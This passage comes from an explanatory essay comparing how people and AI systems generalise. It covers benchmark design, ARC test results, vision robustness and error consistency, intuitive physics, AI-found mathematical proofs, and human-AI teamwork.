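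Neither method is enough alone. A program that labels every mango bad passes every test that requires its answer to stay the same. Scoring questions in pairs reduces this problem. Suppose every yes-or-no question has a partner with a small change and the opposite answer. A model that ignores the change gets exactly half of the questions right, and random guessing gets half right on average. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, random guessing scores 25 per cent on average and the model that ignores the change scores zero.

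Researchers can choose the changes to expose a particular shortcut. Hupkes and colleagues mention HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built in 2019 to test whether models can tell when one sentence follows from another. A model might assume that a sentence follows from any other that shares most of its words, but "the lawyer was thanked by the judge" does not imply "the lawyer thanked the judge". If a model consistently fails on such pairs, its mistakes suggest what kind of rule it is using. These tests therefore provide some evidence about the product, much as extrapolation does for people, but the evidence is indirect because different products can lead to the same mistakes.

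Changing the questions also helps against contamination, since a memorised answer of 13 is wrong if Ann sells her mangoes in the new version. It helps less if the developers have trained the model on thousands of similar variations.

### Withheld combinations and distance from the training data

Splitting a dataset at random into training and test sets keeps individual examples out of training, but not combinations of features. Suppose a collection of photographs shows ten kinds of fruit in ten colours. After a random split, purple papayas will probably appear in both sets. To test whether a model can combine "purple" with "papaya", testers have to remove every purple papaya from the training set but keep other purple fruit and papayas of other colours. If the training set had no purple fruit or no papayas, the model could fail because it had never been trained on that colour or fruit, rather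 than because it couldn't combine them.

The most useful measurement is the difference between a model's accuracy on new photographs of familiar combinations and its accuracy on the withheld combinations. If a model gets 95 per cent right on familiar combinations and 60 per cent on withheld ones, it recognises the parts well but has trouble putting them together. SCAN and COGS apply this idea to language. Like other held-out tests, they measure the operation, although a model that succeeds on many withheld combinations probably has a product with reusable parts.

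Thalmann and Schulz describe a similar test in people, in which Jagadish and colleagues (2023) taught participants to find rewards that followed either a straight line or a repeating wave. The participants then did remarkably well on their first trial with the sum of the two patterns, which they had never practised.

Instead of removing particular combinations, researchers can measure how far test cases are from the training data. One common measure for whole distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ the new one,

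$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

If half the mangoes in the first orchard are soft and 80 per cent in the second are, the divergence is 0.19. It would be zero if the orchards were the same. If the second orchard has any mangoes of a kind that never occurs in the first, the divergence is infinite, however slight the difference. The *Wasserstein distance* avoids this by measuring the average distance the mangoes would have to move on the chart to turn one distribution into the other. If the second orchard's mangoes are each 0.05 softer but otherwise the same, the distance is 0.05.

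To judge how new a single case is, a tester can measure its distance from the nearest training example, often using the network's internal representation of the cases. With language models, a common substitute is *perplexity*, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Low perplexity is ambiguous, because the text may have been in the training data or may be new but ordinary.

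These numbers describe the test and do not measure generalisation by themselves. They become informative when a researcher plots accuracy against them. The plot is the machine counterpart of a generalisation gradient, but it shows how often the answers are right instead of how strong the responses are. Both have the same problem with the horizontal axis, since a case can be close by one measure and far by another.

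### The ARC tests

Thalmann and Schulz set out three requirements for comparing generalisation in people and AI systems: researchers should define the ability and how they will measure it, use tasks from several domains, and choose tasks unknown to the test-takers. They call Chollet's 2019 ARC benchmark a first step in that direction.

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, for instance by changing the colour of the smallest shape. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second. The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge, only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. Because every puzzle has its own rule, the test-taker has to form a rule during the test and then apply it. ARC therefore measures process and operation together, which few other tests for machines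 do, but a wrong answer does not show which of the two failed.

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) replaces the grid pairs with small turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore to find out how each one works and what its goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so it also measures how efficiently the player learns.

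| Test | Earlier score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (frontier models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | No earlier score | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The o3 score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025). ARC Prize verified Astra's scores, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The Fable score comes from his article *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month.

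When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, people as a group could solve all of its environments, though any one person may not have solved them all. The standard for ARC-AGI-2 was that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. A model that scores 100 per cent may therefore outperform most individuals.

Between March and November 2026, frontier models went from almost nothing to most of the available score on the standard setup, and one of them reached the maximum on the adapted one. These results show that such models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Because of how the games are scored, part of the gain may have come from solving games in fewer actions rather than from solving more of them, but needing less experience to learn a rule is also an improvement in generalisation.

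It is harder to say how general the improvement is. Memorised answers probably don't explain the whole gain, because ARC Prize keeps some tasks unpublished to check scores. Practice is a more plausible explanation, since developers can train models on similar puzzles or games once a test is public. This matters because, in the research on working memory, people who practised improved by more than a standard deviation on similar tasks but by almost nothing on tests of reasoning. Models may well transfer their practice better than people do, but a higher ARC score alone can't show that.

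Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on the adapted one, so much of what it lacked on the standard setup came from how the testers ran it. The higher score is a better measure of what the model can do with suitable support, while the lower score better reflects how it copes with a new kind of task that nobody has prepared it for, since people adapted the other setup with OpenAI's models in mind. Fable scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, which puts it ahead of Astra there, and that score cannot fairly be compared with Astra's 100 per cent on the adapted setup.

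Li and Flanigan's comparison of dates suggests a stricter test. Researchers could test the November models, with their setups unchanged, on games of a different design invented later. If the models did about as well as on ARC-AGI-3, practice with its style of game could not explain much of their success. If their scores fell back towards zero while people still solved the new games easily, most of the gain would have been specific to ARC-AGI-3.

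## Do people and machines generalise differently?

A person and a model could get the same score on an ARC test in quite different ways. Ilievski and colleagues argue that people and machines generalise differently, starting with how they form generalisations.

### From different processes to different answers

Their argument has four steps:

1. People mainly generalise by abstraction. Statistical machine learning, which includes neural networks, fits a model to large amounts of data.
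2. Because the processes differ, so do the products. People end up with sparse concepts and rules, and machines with statistical patterns and probability distributions.
3. These products behave differently on new cases. People recombine their concepts or carry them into another domain by analogy, while statistical patterns fail when a task is too far from the training data.
4. Making machines generalise like people therefore requires new methods.

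The most promising methods, in their view, are neurosymbolic, which means that they combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic.

Even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion follows only if existing methods could not reach the same answers in another way. The conclusion also matters only to someone who wants human-like generalisation. A hospital buying a program to read X-rays might prefer one that generalises better than its doctors.

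Ilievski and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt that process alone explains why people and machines generalise differently. People can learn from a few examples partly because they already know, from evolution and experience, what to expect of objects and other people. Two learners with the same process would still generalise differently if only one started with that knowledge.

### Ten properties of machine methods

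Ilievski and colleagues score three families of methods on ten properties. *Statistical* methods fit a model to data. *Analytical* methods, such as Plotkin's use of logical clauses, work with an explicit theory. *Instance-based* methods, such as nearest neighbour, compare new cases with stored ones. Partial success counts as a minus. The last column gives a judgement on whether the statistical score still holds for the large neural systems of late 2026.

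| Property | Statistical | Analytical | Instance-based | Statistical score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions on cases from the same source | + | − | − | Holds |
| Ability to approximate any pattern | + | − | + | Holds |
| Efficiency with large amounts of data | + | − | + | Holds |
| Learning from a few examples | − | + | + | Out of date |
| Robustness to noise and shifted data | − | − | + | Too harsh |
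| Compositionality | − | + | − | Too harsh |
| Handling complex data, such as text with images | + | − | − | Holds |
| Memorising training examples | − | − | + | Doubtful |
| Explicit manipulation of knowledge | − | + | − | Out of date |
| Explainable predictions | − | + | − | Mostly holds |

An ARC puzzle provides only a few examples of its rule, and the best models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-2, so the minus for learning from a few examples is hard to defend. These models have trained on an enormous amount of other material, but people also bring decades of experience to the puzzles.

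For robustness and compositionality, a minus is still right if a plus requires guaranteed success. People would then get a minus too, since Lake and Baroni's participants got a fifth of the new instructions wrong. The score for memorisation is odd, because ordinary networks can memorise almost all of a training set with random labels. It makes more sense if it refers to reliable recall, since language models misstate facts from their training data.

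Ilievski and colleagues suggest theorem proving as one test of manipulating knowledge, and AI systems have become extremely good at it. The researchers could reply that a language model working with a proof checker is a hybrid of statistical and analytical methods, much like the ones they recommend. The minus for explainable predictions has held up better. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, although translating a model's internal activity into text is becoming practical.

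Ilievski and colleagues give instance-based methods a plus for robustness, but they acknowledge that this rating depends on how a program measures similarity. A nearest-neighbour program that compared photographs pixel by pixel could fail if someone moved the camera slightly.

### Do the processes differ?

Thalmann and Schulz argue that AI systems generalise by the same mechanisms as people. Both can use simple rules, similarity to known cases, and abstract rules such as "the first syllable comes back at the end". Their evidence includes Dasgupta and colleagues' work on rules and exemplars in neural networks, and Lake and Baroni's network for abstract rules. In their view, people and machines differ in how they abstract patterns and apply them to unfamiliar objects, and machines often do better.

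People start by guessing which features of a task matter, and largely ignore the others. They learn quickly if the guess is right. If the relevant features later change, people find it hard to stop attending to the old ones, as John Kruschke found in 1996. People also prefer simple rules. They learn straight-line relationships faster than curved ones, and in a 2015 study by Donkin and colleagues, about a third of the participants sorted objects by a rule even though the categories did not follow one.

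A neural network can adjust its use of a huge number of features at once, without first forming a hypothesis about which matter. It may therefore pick up patterns that people miss, but may also rely on features people would consider irrelevant. Thalmann and Schulz give the example of a network that recognises cows by the green background they usually appear against.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. A difference in how learners abstract patterns is a difference in process, so Thalmann and Schulz accept much of what Ilievski and colleagues say about where the contrast comes from, but they don't think the difference generally leaves machines worse off. "Using a rule" is also a broad description. A student and a network may both answer as if colour alone mattered, even if the student thought of that rule after two examples and the network approached it through thousands of small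 changes to its weights.

### Different routes to the same answers

Different processes can produce the same product. For example, one program can fit a straight line to data by gradient descent and another by solving an equation, and both can arrive at the same line.

Different products can also give the same answer in every case. Suppose one program predicts a mango's sweetness with the formula

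$$0.6 \times \text{colour} + 0.4 \times \text{softness}.$$

Another program stores two mangoes instead of a formula for sweetness, one at (1, 1) with an importance of 0.4 and one at (1, 0) with an importance of 0.2. To find how similar a new mango is to a stored one, it multiplies their colours, multiplies their softnesses and adds the two results. It then multiplies each similarity by the stored mango's importance and adds the products.

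For a new mango at (0.5, 0.8), the formula gives 0.62. The similarities are 1.3 and 0.5, and 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 is also 0.62. The two programs agree about every possible mango, because for colour $c$ and softness $s$,

$$0.4(c+s) + 0.2c = 0.6c + 0.4s.$$

The two programs always make the same predictions, although one follows a rule and the other compares cases. Psychologists also use models that can be seen as both rule-based and similarity-based. For example, Wu and colleagues describe Gaussian process regression, a model of how people learn functions, as using similarity between cases to define a distribution over possible functions.

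More often, two products agree on familiar cases and differ on others. In a study by Vermaercke and colleagues, for example, rats and people did equally well by the end of training, but the people then had more trouble than the rats with new stimuli that required combining features. The researchers attributed the rats' success to a strategy based on similarity.

This supports Ilievski and colleagues' view that different kinds of learning can lead to different answers on new cases. But people's preference for rules, usually one of their strengths, hindered them here. Direct comparisons are therefore needed to establish whether people and machines differ on a particular task, and which does better.

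### Recognising distorted images

Some of the best comparisons come from vision, because people and networks can look at the same pictures and choose from the same labels. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested people and three well-known networks on photographs with twelve kinds of distortion, such as blur, noise and rotation. People and networks assigned each photograph to one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair, and the people completed 82,880 trials in total.

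People and networks did about equally well when only the colours of the images changed. People did better with all the other distortions, often by a wide margin. With strong noise, one network classified almost every image as a bottle.

The researchers then trained new networks on distorted images. Each network easily beat people on the distortion it had trained on, but rarely did well on others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on noise that varied pixels' brightness, although the two look much alike to people. Even networks trained on eight kinds of image scored only 11 to 14 per cent on a kind of noise left out of their training. Guessing would have scored 6 per cent, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70.

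Three years later, the accuracy gap had nearly closed. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images (*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, 2021). The best models matched or beat people on most sets, and adding training data helped more than using an advanced design.

To find out whether people and models also made the same mistakes, they used *error consistency*. Two observers who are each right 95 per cent of the time must agree on at least 90 per cent of images, even if they never make the same mistake, so raw agreement means little. Error consistency corrects for this:

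$$\kappa = \frac{c-e}{1-e}, \qquad e = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Here $c$ is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong, $p$ and $q$ are their accuracies, and $e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The score is 1 when the observers make all their mistakes on the same images and about 0 when their mistakes are unrelated.

Averaged over the 17 sets, CLIP's agreement score with people was 0.28, while two standard networks scored about 0.21. Networks often agreed much more with each other. On sketches, two networks of different design trained on the same photographs scored 0.74, while two of the same design scored 0.44 when one had trained on photographs repainted in various artistic styles. On images reduced to their edges, the corresponding scores were 0.68 and 0.10. So the training data seem to affect a network's mistakes more than its design does, which fits the idea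 that networks learn whatever regularities their data contain.

More accurate models also made more human-like mistakes on five of the sets, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other twelve, where the best models were more accurate than people. This difference may be partly due to how $\kappa$ is calculated. Suppose a person is right about 60 per cent of images and a model about 90 per cent, and the model fails only on images that the person also gets wrong. Their mistakes overlap as much as the two accuracies allow, yet $\kappa$ is only 0.29. A low $\kappa$ is therefore weaker evidence of a different strategy when the model is much more accurate than the person.

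The models of 2021 might have seen blurred and noisy pictures on the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that are very unlikely to occur there. One rebuilds a photograph from small unrelated pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The paper compared 58 vision models with 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials. The best model and the best person did about equally well on three distortions, though people beat every model on the strongest version of one of them. The best model was far ahead on the other three. Choosing the best of 58 models for each condition favours the machines somewhat, but a few years earlier people would still have won easily.

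The models' error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Li, Klein and colleagues conclude that the models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like. This is plausible, although the ceiling on $\kappa$ applies here too, especially for the distortions on which the models were far more accurate than people.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 data in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* and also found that no model's overall agreement with people came close to people's agreement with each other. Models trained on both images and text came closest most consistently. On moderately difficult images, several models matched people's wrong labels nearly as often as people matched each other's.

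*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) examined a decade of models that describe scenes in words. The only type of error that remained significant in recent multimodal models was that they sometimes relied on different parts of the picture than people do. Of the error types, this one also made the models' descriptions differ least from people's, so it may be easy to miss in ordinary use.

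### Blocks and astronauts

Early multimodal language models did much worse on tasks from the psychology of common sense. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023) tested five models, including GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, on pictures from published experiments on people.

One task was to judge whether a tower of two to four wooden blocks was stable. People were right only 66 per cent of the time, and GPT-4V was the only model significantly above chance. Its answers accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in people's judgements, while the figure was 35 per cent when one person's answers were compared with the average person's.

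In another task, people and models saw larger towers and judged how many blocks would fall if a particular one were removed. GPT-4V and a small model called Fuyu were nearly as accurate as people. But when asked how responsible that block was for keeping the others up, Fuyu answered 100 out of 100 every time. Its near-human score on the first question therefore did not show that it had a usable idea of support.

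For intuitive psychology, the pictures showed an astronaut's route across different kinds of ground towards a package. People can infer from such a route which ground the astronaut finds tiring and which package the astronaut wants. The models' answers were only weakly related to people's.

These models are now several generations old. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested whether a newer model could learn the physics of blocks through practice. They trained copies of an open model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 pictures for each of four tasks. In one task, the model had to judge whether a tower was stable, and in the others it had to move a misplaced block to the right position. They trained some copies to imitate correct answers. They had others learn by trial and error, because many psychologists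 believe children learn physics by handling things.

Both methods worked about equally well on the trained task. On stability, for example, the copies were right 97 and 94 per cent of the time. But neither method produced a model that reliably transferred what it had learned to the other tasks. A copy that scored about 20 out of 20 at centring the top block of a tower scored slightly below zero when it had to centre a block lying on the floor.

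The study had no human participants, and its model was far smaller than the strongest systems of 2026, so the result may not apply to those systems. It does show that a model can be almost perfectly accurate on thousands of new pictures and still have learned only a very narrow skill, much as people do when they practise working-memory tasks.

### What makes a comparison fair

In that study, some of the failures were due to the format of the answer rather than the physics. One copy of the model had learned by trial and error to give two numbers, for moving a block sideways and upwards. When a new task required only the sideways number, it often gave two anyway. Its average score was 5.4 across all answers and 12.8 across those in the correct format. The researchers could also read a tower's stability from the model's internal activity, even though the model did not reliably use that information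 in new tasks.

Linguists and psychologists call this the difference between *competence*, what a learner knows, and *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. People show it too. Most of Gick and Holyoak's participants could solve the tumour problem once they had a hint. If an experimenter gives people practice trials and a chance to ask questions, but gives a model one prompt and counts every badly formatted answer as wrong, the comparison measures people's competence and the model's performance. Thalmann and Schulz cite evidence that small changes in instructions alter how people understand a task, and a model's score can likewise change considerably with the wording of the prompt.

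Geirhos and colleagues took several steps to make their 2018 comparison fair. Their networks had learned 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, which most people could not name, so the researchers grouped the categories into the 16 everyday ones. They also showed people each image for only a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that limited further processing, because the networks passed each image through their layers only once. This makes human and machine vision easier to compare, but the results may understate what people can do with more time. In *LAION-C*, people had 2.5 seconds per image, so a very short glimpse cannot explain why the best models did so well there.

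The choice of test cases alone can create a difference. In 2016 Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71 on average, while the drop for computer programs was 0.14. They concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the programs lacked. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) points out that the researchers had chosen images at the point where people stopped recognising the object. When images were chosen at the point where a network stopped recognising it, the drop was fairly large for the network and small for people.

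Earlier experience is the hardest thing to equalise. An engineer can at least describe a network's training data, but a person has no list of everything they have seen. Xu and colleagues therefore say that "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning for people. Instead, they rank distortions by how much they lower human accuracy:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_u}{s_u}.$$

Here $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_u$ are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, converted to log-odds, and $s_u$ is the spread of their accuracies on undistorted images. If people average 3 on clear images (about 95 per cent correct) and 0 on blurred ones (50 per cent), and the spread on clear images is 0.5, the score is −6. Researchers can use the score to compare models on equally hard sets of blurred and noisy images. However, it measures difficulty, not novelty; for example, people have trouble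 recognising things in thick fog even if they have often seen fog.

Counting examples does not solve the problem either. The model in the block study had 10,000 pictures for each task, while an adult who judges a tower from one picture has handled solid objects since infancy, and nobody knows how many pictures that experience is equivalent to. Researchers can compare what people and models do after the same few examples, but this does not show which learns better from scratch.

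### Proofs of open problems

An unsolved mathematical problem has no human solution to copy. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

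The following month, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. According to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026), the company's system found the proof on the third day of a run.

These results are much stronger evidence of generalisation than high scores on published tests, because the finished proofs could not have been in the training data and the developers did not know the solutions. They make it hard to maintain that systems built on statistical learning fail whenever a task goes well beyond what they have seen. Ilievski and colleagues could reply that mathematics is a special case, since it has a huge literature and a computer can check each attempt. They could also say that an open problem may be close to known results in ways nobody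 had noticed, and there is no agreed measure of distance that could settle this.

But we can learn little from a proof about how the system found it. The same proof could come from forming a new abstraction, as a mathematician might, or from trying a vast number of combinations of known techniques and keeping the one that worked. Human proofs also reveal little about how they were found, since they rarely record failed attempts, but we can at least ask the mathematician.

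To help distinguish the two, researchers could also look at the failed attempts, or test whether the system can use the central idea of its proof on a related problem without another long search. We would expect a mathematician who had understood the idea to solve some such problems quickly. It would also help to know how many open problems the systems tried and failed to solve, because published proofs include only the successes.

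### When people and machines work together

Ilievski and colleagues say that people and machines can cooperate even if they reach their conclusions by different processes, but the model's output has to fit human concepts. For example, a doctor can compare a program's conclusion with their own if "benign" and "malignant" mean the same thing in both.

Differences in generalisation can be useful, because a team has more to gain when its members' error consistency is low. Suppose a doctor and a program each get 80 per cent of yes-or-no diagnoses right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right in 64 per cent of cases, both be wrong in 4 per cent and disagree in 32 per cent. If they could always tell who was right when they disagreed, they would reach 96 per cent together, compared with 80 per cent if they made exactly the same mistakes.

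When the doctor and the program disagree, she can't easily tell who is right. In this example, each is right in half of the disagreements, so her accuracy will still be 80 per cent whether she always trusts her own judgement, always defers to the program or tosses a coin.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Teams also tended to gain when the people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. This would make sense if people are fairly good at spotting a weaker partner's mistakes but sometimes overrule a stronger partner when it is right. The experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the averages may not hold for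 current systems. If AI is now more often the stronger partner, the problem may have become more common.

Shared concepts become important when the partners disagree and neither can check the answer directly. Ilievski and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts one type of tumour when the doctor diagnoses another. The prediction alone gives the doctor no reason to change her mind. An explanation in terms she can check, such as the shape of the tumour's edge, might show her something she had missed, or show that the program had relied on a mark left by the scanner. The explanation must also describe what actually led to the prediction, because a plausible story made up afterwards could persuade her to accept a wrong answer.

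In mathematics, people can rely more on agreement on outputs, because a proof checker can establish whether a proof is valid without anyone understanding it. People must still check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about, so even here they need to share the concepts in the question with the machine. Whether they also need to share the concepts in the answer depends on what they want it for.

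Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm in November 2026 for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (November 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The researchers contributed by verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result. An engineer can use the algorithm without understanding why it works, but researchers who want to extend it to new problems need the ideas in a form they can follow.
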